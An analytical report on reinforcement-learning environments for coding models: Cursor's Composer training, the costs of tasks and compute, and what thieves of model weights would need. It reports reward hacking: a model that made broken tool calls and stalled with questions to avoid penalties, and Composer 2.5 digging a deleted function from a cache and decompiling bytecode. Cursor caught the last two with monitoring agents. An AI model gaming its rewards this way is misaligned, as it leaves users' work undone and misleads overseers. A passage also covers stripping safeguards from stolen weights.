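Cursor used its previous model, Composer 1.5, to set up the repositories for many of Composer 2's training environments, as Jain, Warner and Zhai describe in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*. One agent read the code, proposed ten commands that should work once the project was correctly installed, and described their expected output. A second agent received three of those commands and had to install whatever they needed. If a command failed or the output didn't match, the second agent tried again, and after five failures the system discarded the environment.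 The agents often invented missing pieces, including placeholder images and fake database tables. One large blockchain project wouldn't start until the agent created a fake user to log in with.

The finished model improved on Kimi K2.5 by very different amounts:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Gain over Cursor's test of Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
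| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

### Why the gain was largest on Cursor's own kind of task

CursorBench's tasks come from Cursor engineers' sessions with coding agents. In one, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded, and points the agent to some logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in the tool that converts the source code into a form the computer can run.

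The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Only a tenth of the open tasks in SWE-rebench V2 require changing more than 181 lines. Cursor had trained Composer 2 on tasks like these, but Moonshot had no large free collection of them for training Kimi.

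SWE-bench Multilingual, by contrast, tests the repair of well-described bugs in public projects. Open tasks cover this work better, and Kimi was already good at it, so the model had less room to improve.

The harness also explains part of the gain. Kimi scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual when Moonshot tested it and 65.1 when Cursor did. If Moonshot's figure is a fair measure of Kimi's ability, Composer 2 leads by 0.7 points, and most of the apparent gain comes from learning to work in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench the lead shrinks less, from 14.4 points to 10.9. CursorBench has no outside score for comparison, so some of the 25-point gain there may also come from familiarity with Cursor's tools.

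Familiarity with the tasks can't explain the whole result, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on CursorBench, more than Composer 2, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2. Those models presumably hadn't practised on Cursor's private tasks, so a model can do well on the benchmark through general programming ability. GLM-5, the strongest of the other open models that Cursor tested, came within about 2 points of Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench but was 18.6 points behind on CursorBench. Cursor's training seems to have closed a gap between open models and the best closed ones on messy tasks with incomplete instructions.

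### Why the environments can't take all the credit

Composer 2 differs from Kimi K2.5 in its added pretraining as well as its reinforcement learning, and Cursor has evidence that the pretraining mattered. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model different amounts of added pretraining on code. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's code earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

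The environments were the same for all three copies, so the pretraining must have caused the difference. Cursor didn't report what Composer 2 would have scored without that pretraining, so nobody can tell how many of the 25 points came from the private tasks.

One of Cursor's findings does concern reinforcement learning alone. Throughout that stage, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose on problems held out of training. Cursor concludes that the training widened the range of problems the model could solve, though, as Cheng and colleagues showed, the training may only have made rare approaches more common.

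The result is encouraging for outside developers. Moonshot had already made Kimi K2.5 a capable agent, yet training on these tasks still did more than make the model consistent.

### Users as a source of tasks

Cursor bases tasks on what its customers do, and it also uses their reactions as rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor puts a version of the model into its product, collects billions of tokens of interactions, and converts what users do next into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version on its benchmarks to make sure it hasn't got worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may use several versions in one day.

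This kind of training needs no simulated environment, because the customer's project is the environment. It also needs no simulated user, which is the hardest part to get right. A container can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but it is much harder to imitate a programmer who gives vague instructions and changes their mind.

A trial on Composer 1.5 produced modest improvements. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. User reactions are a noisy signal, and Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to make any progress.

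Training on live users' responses doesn't prevent reward hacking. Cursor initially threw away examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later it started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Customers complain when a trick leaves their work undone, so live use can expose hacks that a flawed test suite would miss.

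An outside developer with no product can't copy any of this. It can buy or generate tasks that resemble real work, but it has to guess what real users would ask for and accept.

### What the two teams did next

For *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025), Prime Intellect gave the same model more reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, software engineering and other work with tools, in environments that are all public. This would be a good test of whether open tasks can make a good programming agent, but the model card has no scores.

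Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, again starting from Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model improves during reinforcement learning until it "begins to get most training problems correct". This left Cursor short of hard tasks, a problem INTELLECT-3 hadn't yet reached. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

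It makes some of them by deleting features, much as Baidu's SWE-Hub does. In the calendar library from the earlier example, an agent might remove all the code for repeating events while leaving everything else working. The model being trained must then write that feature again, and its reward depends on the tests that covered the original. A large, well-tested codebase can supply many such tasks, and they take far more work than fixing a five-line bug.

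The training tasks also leave clues behind. In one, Composer 2.5 found an old cache file from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor caught both by using AI agents to monitor the rollouts.

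The new model was better on every benchmark in Cursor's *Composer*, a product page that also lists two leading closed models of the time:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |

Composer 2's CursorBench score is lower in this table because version 3.1 of the benchmark has harder tasks. For the closed models, the CursorBench row gives the best result at any effort setting, and the other two rows use figures from the models' developers. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

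Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same weights, so a better base can't explain the improvement. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 was less than 1 point above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, while Composer 2.5 is almost 7 points above it. The gain was again largest on CursorBench, and Composer 2.5 was still far behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of work.

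Besides using more and harder tasks, Cursor trained for longer and introduced a method that corrects individual mistakes inside a long rollout. The method inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, records how the hint changes what the model is likely to do, and trains the model to behave that way without the hint. Cursor didn't report the effect of each change separately.

Cursor estimates that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training, and the other 15% into Moonshot's creation of Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from.

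After that, Cursor stopped being an outside developer. It developed its next major model, Grok 4.5, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's release in July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor the following month, which gave the team access to what Cursor (2026) calls the largest fleet of GPUs in the world.

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work with code. The team also needed problems that the best existing models couldn't solve. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution. Deciding what counts as success is the part of this work at which agents have proved least reliable. Large groups of agents then built and tested the environments, some of which Cursor believes would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

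Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. CursorBench draws on that code, so Cursor left the benchmark out of its comparison. Keeping a benchmark private prevents it from leaking into training data through the public internet, but the company that owns it can still contaminate it.

A later joint model, Grok 4.7, used a larger base and a longer reinforcement learning run with more tasks that take many hours. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, it scored 46.3% on a newer CursorBench, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7%. The team had its own base, far more compute and years of user data, but its model still trailed the leader on Cursor's own benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored 51.8%. Composer 2.5 was still the newest Composer in December 2026.

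### What the comparison says about open and private tasks

The two original runs differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | INTELLECT-3 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (used per token) | 106 billion (12 billion) | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) |
| Training before reinforcement learning | imitation of about 6 million examples | added pretraining on code, then short SFT |
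| Tasks | about 73,000 open ones, plus software repairs | private, number not published |
| GPUs | 512 for two months | not published |
| People credited | 22 | 54 |
| Compared with | the original developer's finished version of the same base | the model it started from |

INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 also have no benchmark in common, so comparing INTELLECT-3's 6-point lead in mathematics with Composer 2's 25-point lead on CursorBench does not tell us how much better private tasks are.

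It is safer to conclude only that, for mathematics, science and short programs, an outside developer with good weights did not need to buy tasks in late 2025. Imitating someone else's reasoning and then training on free tasks was enough to outperform a competent lab's own version of the model. A developer starting today from a leading lab's finished model would find those tasks much too easy.

Private tasks probably helped Cursor a lot with everyday software work. Its gains were consistently largest on the kinds of work its tasks imitated, which are rare in open collections. But Cursor could have seen the same pattern if it had trained on open tasks in its own harness, with the same added pretraining and the same very large amount of compute.

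Comparing open tasks with private ones would require training two copies of one model, one on each collection, with the same method and number of GPU-hours, and then testing both on work that neither collection was built to resemble. Cursor's experiment with the Qwen model instead kept the environments fixed and varied the pretraining. The closest published test of new tasks is still by Zeng and colleagues, who gave a saturated model either new puzzles or its old problems. Their puzzles were free, and their model was about 700 times smaller than Kimi K2.5.

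## When are GPUs the tighter limit?

Prime Intellect stopped training INTELLECT-3 while the model's scores were still rising, but Cursor ran short of hard tasks. Whether an outside actor runs short of GPUs or hard tasks first depends mainly on how much GPU time it can usefully spend on each task.

### What one task costs in compute

The best-known estimate comes from Mechanize, the company that sells software-engineering environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the length of a rollout. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, and an attempt at the harder tasks that leading labs were using by August 2025 took about 100,000. Lengths were growing roughly fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. For the price of a token they used xAI's Grok 4, which cost $15 per million output tokens.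 With 64 rollouts per task:

$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

Developers use a task several times, in trial runs as well as the final one. Five uses bring the total to $2,400.

They argue that a lab should value its compute at the customer price, because it could have sold the same GPU time. A lab that buys a task for $100 and spends $2,400 of compute on it is therefore saving money in the wrong place, since a poor task wastes most of the compute. With the 100,000 tokens used at the time, the same calculation gives $480 over five uses, close to the $500 they considered a sensible minimum price for a task.

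Mechanize benefits if labs believe this, and the post ends by recruiting engineers to build environments. Some of the inputs to the cost estimate look high. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 for its first reasoning model. A group size of 16 would cut the cost to $120 a run. They also charge every token at the output price, although much of a coding rollout consists of files and test results that the model only reads.

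An outside actor that runs its own copy of a model and has no customers loses no sales by using its GPUs for training. Suppose its GPUs process a million tokens for $1. A rollout then costs $0.50, a run costs $32 per task, and using a task in five runs costs $160. Reflection's figures suggest that this cost per rollout is realistic. It generated more than 100 million rollouts on about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, or 7 million GPU-hours. Each rollout therefore took about four GPU-minutes, including the weight updates, which costs $0.21 at $3 per GPU-hour.

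Mechanize's rule that task spending should keep pace with compute spending now leads to the opposite conclusion. The actor would spend a total of $160 on compute for each task, so a $2,000 task would cost more than 12 times as much as the compute used on it. The rule therefore supports buying automatically made tasks like OpenSWE's, which cost $163 each after filtering. The actor should also use larger groups and more passes to get more out of each task it buys, because GPU time is the cheaper input.

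The change applies less to a company like Cursor, which could use the same GPUs to serve customers.

### A lower estimate and the replies to it

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the cost for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. One reader noted that the number of rollouts roughly matches Mechanize's and asked why the costs differed so much. Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many shorter tasks, and that customer prices could easily be three times what the compute costs the company.

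Another reader, commenting at Redwood Research, thought the estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a lab would want about 100 training steps of 100 rollouts each. That would be right if the developer trained on only one task. In an ordinary run, the steps cover thousands of tasks, and each task may get only one group of rollouts.

| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Rollouts per task | Compute per task |
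|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, five uses | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt | $0.10–$1 | 100–1,000 | $10–$1,000 |
| Greenblatt's prices, second reader's rollouts | $0.10–$1 | 10,000 | $1,000–$10,000 |
| Own copy at $1 per million tokens, five uses | $0.50 | 320 | $160 |
| Reflection's GPU time at $3 an hour, five uses | $0.21 | 320 | $68 |

The last two rows are the best guide for outside actors, but the figures in them could be several times too low for someone who runs a large model inefficiently or whose tasks are much longer than Reflection's.

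### What happened to Mechanize's forecast

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. About halfway through that year, Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. Prices at the top of the market may have risen since, but the forecast looks too high for the average task. Greenblatt had agreed with the forecast's direction but expected it to overstate average spending by a factor of ten or more.

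They also expected labs to move away from automatically generated tasks and towards full-time experts. Demand for experts grew, as the revenues of Mercor and Halluminate show, but so did automatic generation, for example at Cursor and Reflection. The forecast underestimated how much of the engineering a good coding model could take over.

### Complements and substitutes

Mechanize's argument depends on tasks and compute being *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If they were *substitutes*, more of one could make up for a shortage of the other. The difference shows up in an invented training run:

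| Tasks | GPU-hours | Gain if complements | Gain if substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 4.5 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.5 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 8 points | 8 points |

If the two inputs are complements, doubling either one alone adds half a point, while doubling both adds four points. Doubling either one gives half the gain of doubling both if they are substitutes.

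Real training falls in between. Larger groups and repeated passes let extra compute replace some tasks, but once the model solves nearly all its tasks, compute and tasks behave like complements.

Better data can also replace compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the pretraining compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. This is the clearest measurement of data quality replacing compute, but the runs were tiny by current standards, and reinforcement learning tasks may not follow the same pattern.

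### Why the larger bill can mislead

Suppose a company has spent $9 million on GPUs and $1 million on tasks. Another $1 million would increase its compute by 11% or double its number of tasks. If the model has already mastered its tasks, the company should buy more tasks, even though GPUs account for 90% of its costs.

Barber and Denain compare about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026 with the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments. This comparison doesn't show that compute is the tighter limit, because the two figures come from different companies and OpenAI's covers pretraining and experiments as well as reinforcement learning.

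Low spending on environments could even be a sign that good ones are scarce. Greenblatt expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute, because an established industry sells compute in bulk, while good environments are hard to scale up quickly. Greenblatt also calculated that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. A million is about the size of Reflection's filtered collection. A lab that could spend $1 billion well on environments would have good reason to do so.

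### A budget for 512 GPUs

An outside actor with 512 GPUs, the number behind INTELLECT-3, gets at most about 750,000 GPU-hours from them in two months. Rental prices depend on the provider, the type of GPU and the length of the contract, so this table assumes three:

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 750,000 GPU-hours | Task price at which 5,000 tasks cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.5 million | $300 |
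| $3 | $2.25 million | $450 |
| $4 | $3 million | $600 |

At the usual prices, 5,000 human-built tasks cost $1 million to $10 million. The break-even prices are all near the bottom of the usual range, so the tasks would probably cost more than the GPUs. The tasks would also take longer to get, since a vendor may need months to build them.

To find the tighter limit, the actor has to work out how long the tasks would keep the GPUs busy. With groups of 64 and five passes, 5,000 tasks provide 1.6 million rollouts. The GPU-hours and the tasks then run out together if each rollout takes 28 GPU-minutes:

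| GPU time per rollout | GPU-hours for 5,000 tasks, five passes | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 80,000 | tasks |
| 28 minutes | about 750,000 | neither |
| 5 hours | 8 million | GPUs |

INTELLECT-3's rollouts took about 3 GPU-minutes each. At that rate, the 5,000 tasks would use only about 11% of the GPU-hours, and the actor would need about 47,000 suitable tasks to use them all. A model that used ten times as many parameters per token and wrote ten times as much text would need roughly 100 times as much GPU time, or 5 GPU-hours per rollout. The actor's GPU-hours would then be enough for less than half of one pass through the 5,000 tasks.

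The break-even point depends heavily on the number of useful passes per task, which is a guess. It rises to 2.3 GPU-hours per rollout if a task is worth only one pass, and falls to less than 6 GPU-minutes if a task is worth 25, as in the mathematics study by Tan and colleagues. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Under that rule, many tasks would last only a few passes.

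### The case for compute

Compute probably constrains labs most when they can't buy it freely. Lambert's account in Interconnects of visiting Chinese labs describes them as desperate for more Nvidia chips. Everyone was "limited in progress" by the shortage and would have bought more if they could. These labs make many of their own environments, but they can't get enough chips even when they have the money. They were talking about model development as a whole, though, and pretraining may account for much of the shortage. Researchers also spoke well of Huawei's chips for running finished models. Generating rollouts is similar work, and INTELLECT-3's training used nearly three-quarters of its reinforcement learning GPUs for it, so Huawei's chips might ease the shortage more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

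Longer tasks make compute scarcer for everyone. A task that takes hours uses far more GPU time than a short bug fix, but each rollout still produces only one score. If lengths keep growing fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the 3-minute rollout in the table will take 75 minutes in two years.

Cheaper computing offsets some of this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On a hard mathematics benchmark, for example, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach a score that GPT-5.2 matched in December with about 5 million. This trend helps developers working a year or two behind the frontier more than those training the strongest available model on the longest tasks.

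Larger models raise both the minimum number of GPUs and the running cost. A common way of training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model the size of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, would therefore need more than 16 terabytes, or the memory of about 120 H200s, before any rollouts start. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

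Even finding suitable tasks takes compute. Four attempts at each of the 176,000 open software tasks, at 30 GPU-minutes per attempt, would take 352,000 GPU-hours, nearly half of the budget above. With a strong model, the search takes more compute and yields fewer suitable tasks.

More reinforcement learning compute keeps helping as long as suitable tasks remain. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In a log-linear climb, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much additional compute as the one before.

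Those doublings may improve models only a little. Epoch AI describes a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute on each answer raised its score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the first gain. Epoch AI doubts the figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. It also thinks that better and more varied tasks have probably made training compute more effective since then, which is a reason to improve environments.

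### Faster gains from pretraining

Reinforcement learning tasks can't easily make up for a weak base model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as what lets the model use it. If pretraining is improving quickly, anyone with older weights falls behind and needs a great deal of compute to catch up.

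Developers measure pretraining by its *loss*. They have the model predict each token in a text it hasn't seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and average the results. A lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that a recent model that produced major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76 (Pachocki, 2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the correct token.

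*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The acceleration may be partly a one-time recovery. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, so the exact rate is uncertain. Neither point helps an outside actor much, because even a one-time improvement in other companies' base models would leave the actor's older weights behind.

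The same data also show how far a model can improve without better pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a narrower comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

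Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. An outside actor who can't afford pretraining might therefore progress at about half the overall pace. But later training combines tasks, compute and better methods, so these results don't show which of them produced the gain.

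### The case for environments

Barber and Denain argue that without varied, high-quality tasks, a developer who adds compute "risks wasting much of it". Their interviewees work in the industry, and some sell environments, but the experiments on saturated models support this argument. Zeng and colleagues got far more improvement per GPU-hour from new puzzles than from old problems, as we would expect if tasks were the tighter limit.

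Patel and AJ (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, credit reinforcement learning with the rapid progress of reasoning models. They report that, for broader tasks, people have called defining the reward a "dark art", and that even clear environments need a lot of research and testing. GPUs can speed up the testing, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result.

However, better environments won't necessarily cause a sudden jump in progress. Greenblatt thinks they already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would mostly keep progress on its existing path. That forecast is about leading labs, and an outside actor with poor tasks has more room to catch up if it can get tasks that those labs have already learned to make.

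### Where each limit applies

*Model size.* For small models, the tightest limit may be access to a good teacher model rather than GPUs or tasks. Patel and AJ hold that distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's answers, works better than reinforcement learning at that size. A mid-sized model can still learn from free tasks, so its owner will often run out of GPU time before tasks. For a very strong model, GPUs and tasks both become tighter limits, because each rollout takes more compute and fewer existing tasks are hard enough.

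GPUs are more likely to be the tighter limit when tasks are long. A few thousand tasks won't keep several hundred GPUs busy for two months if each rollout takes a few GPU-minutes, but if each takes several GPU-hours, the same cluster can't get through those tasks once in that time. Long tasks are also scarce and expensive to build, so an actor may have to find enough of them before it discovers that it can't afford the compute.

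*Type of actor.* The most likely limits, assuming that each actor has a working training system, are:

| Actor | Tighter limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University group with eight GPUs | GPUs | free tasks outlast its compute, except for narrow skills |
| Start-up with 512 GPUs and a mid-sized open model | GPUs for mathematics and short programs, tasks for specialised work | open collections are large but narrow |
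| Coding company with a strong model and many users | hard tasks | its model soon masters ordinary ones |
| Chinese lab with its own environment builders | Nvidia chips | it can make tasks but can't freely buy chips |
| Rival lab with a large cluster | tasks beyond its best model's ability | it already has compute, sandboxes and ordinary tasks |

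## What would the holder of stolen weights still have to obtain?

Someone who steals a leading model's weights can use the model without any environments. They would need environments only to improve the model, and most motives for stealing a model don't require improving it.

### Using the model as it is

To run a stolen model, a thief needs GPUs, software that matches the network's design, and a harness to use the model as an agent. An unreleased model's design may be secret. In a forum discussion titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guesses that getting such a model working from its weights alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years. But the commenter also calls the scenario unrealistic, because thieves who can reach the weights can probably take important parts of the code too.

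Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, sell it to another government, or publish it for ideological reasons. A thief with an unreleased model could also use it to speed up their own AI research. None of these requires reinforcement learning on new tasks. Removing safeguards does take some training, but that training changes which requests the model refuses without adding ability.

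Criminals have especially little reason to improve a leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. A criminal group with a model that strong would probably gain more from using it as it is than from any further training the group could do.

Rival developers are more likely to want to train the model further, to catch up with the original developer or to build a product for a particular kind of work. Banerjee thinks they would learn little from the weights alone about how the original developer trained the model, so they would have to supply their own tasks and methods.

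### Free tasks and the strongest models

The better the stolen model, the fewer open tasks can improve it. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

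INTELLECT-3's 73,000 open tasks are mostly much easier than that. If a stolen model always solved 98% of them, about 1,460 would be left to train on, enough for fewer than six training steps at INTELLECT-3's rate of 256 tasks per step.

Most open coding tasks aren't useful for training even much weaker models. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) filtered SWE-smith, which had grown to 59,136 tasks, for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. It removed incomplete tasks and tasks with very large test suites, then had the model attempt each remaining task four times. The model solved only about 5,000 tasks on some attempts but not others. A similar filter left about 4,000 tasks from three public sources for the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, with another 10,000 from Scale-SWE in reserve. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA dropped every competition programming problem that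 an open 120-billion-parameter model solved in all eight attempts, leaving 3,500.

Many of the tasks that survive such filters have faulty verifiers. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks its authors judged have a test that rejects correct fixes. Filtering by pass rate doesn't remove the harmful tasks, because some attempts at a faulty task can still pass while others fail, and the verifier's errors then affect the weight update. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks, while filtering by pass rate brought no such gain.

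The audited tasks are public, so a thief could use them too. But SWE-Gym is a small, old collection, and most of its sound tasks would be easy for a leading model.

### What different thieves already have

What a thief lacks depends on what it did before the theft. This comparison is partly guesswork, especially for criminal groups:

| | Criminal group | Company | State-backed lab |
|---|---|---|---|
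| Tasks | free or stolen ones | free or bought ones, and perhaps its users' work | its own, plus any it can buy |
| Verifiers | whatever comes with the tasks | can test and repair them, with practice | its own, tested mainly on weaker models |
| Engineers | probably few who have trained large models | a small specialist team | large teams that already train models |
| Chips | a modest number | rented clusters | large clusters, but perhaps too few of the best chips |
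| Likely use of the weights | as they are, or for sale | a specialised product | research, and further training |

The experiments on small models suggest that a criminal group could teach a model a narrow skill with a few hundred tasks. Broad improvement would require the staff and infrastructure of an AI company, and a group with those would have easier ways to make money.

A company with stolen weights could hire engineers and rent sandboxes, but it would have to hide where its model came from. To get tasks of the right difficulty, it would have to show a vendor where the model fails, and the vendor would wonder how a small company got a model that fails only at the hardest tasks. Many of the best existing tasks are also under exclusive contracts.

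A state-backed lab would have the least left to obtain, because it already has tasks, sandboxes and people who know how to use them. But it chose its tasks to challenge its own models, and a much better stolen model would solve most of them. The lab would then need harder tasks, with verifiers that can withstand a model better at finding loopholes than any the lab has trained.

### Where Chinese labs get their environments

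Chinese labs provide the best evidence of what well-resourced outsiders can obtain. They train strong models but usually trail the American leaders and have less access to American suppliers and chips.

Lambert asked Chinese labs whether they bought the same environments as American labs or had domestic suppliers. He reports in Interconnects that they often built their own because they had found the data industry's work relatively poor, and that ByteDance and Alibaba had in-house labelling teams to help.

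Kourabi and Patel gave a different account four months earlier. They think the American contractor Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Lambert visited both Moonshot and Z.ai.

Both accounts could be true. Lambert was describing how undeveloped China's data industry is, so the complaint about quality may apply mostly to local suppliers. A lab can also build most of its tasks and buy a few important ones. The two accounts differ more clearly on how much the purchases matter, and neither includes contracts or sales figures. Researchers may also have been discreet with an American visitor. A reader who works at one of the labs commented that Lambert had missed the rivalry between the labs, perhaps because people didn't want a visitor to see it.

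The complaint about quality doesn't fit what Surge offers. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 Surge tasks, 1,000 in code repositories and 700 in a terminal. Experts wrote each repository task from scratch, with a detailed specification and hidden tests. For about half of the repository tasks, they also wrote hidden tests to check that existing features still worked. If Chinese labs can buy tasks like these, poor quality is unlikely to be their main reason for building their own. Price, secrecy or a wish to control their own technology would explain it better.

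*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Five of the six were hiring for work on coding or coding agents, and DeepSeek wanted an engineer to develop agent harnesses. The study doesn't cover whether the companies buy environments.

Chinese labs' advertisements for technical jobs required an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American labs, or 3.4 against 5.5 if we count only advertisements that state a figure. This difference may not matter much for building environments. Lambert thinks Chinese labs benefit from young staff who are willing to do unglamorous work, and building environments involves a lot of it, such as checking thousands of tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees valued experience with leading models above training in machine learning, and Lambert found that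 most AI developers in China were devoted users of one such model, Claude, even though it is nominally banned there.

Chips may also be less of an obstacle to this kind of training than to building a model from scratch. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs rarely use domestic chips to pretrain large models but do use them for some later training. If so, a lab that stole a pretrained model would skip the stage that most requires Nvidia's chips.

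Large Chinese labs can probably build ordinary environments themselves and buy some expert ones. It is less clear whether any of these labs could produce enough tasks for a model much more capable than its own. According to Kourabi and Patel, most were still early in scaling up reinforcement learning in January 2026, so they may not yet have faced the shortage of hard tasks that Cursor did.

### Letting the stolen model write its own tasks

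A thief who can't find hard tasks could have the stolen model make them. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), in which Wei, Sun and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta to plant bugs in real code and repair them, starting only with container images of installed projects.

In the calendar library from the earlier example, the model might delete the code for leap years and remove the tests that would reveal the deletion. An automatic check confirms that the original tests pass on the old code and fail on the new code. A second copy of the model is given the removed tests and has to repair the code so that they pass again. Some of its failed repairs become new bugs for later attempts.

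The model also earns a reward for planting bugs of the right difficulty. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, and s is neither 0 nor 1, the reward is:

$$r = 1 - 1.8s$$

The reward is about 0.78 for a valid bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts, 0.10 for one it repairs half the time, and −0.8 for one it always or never repairs.

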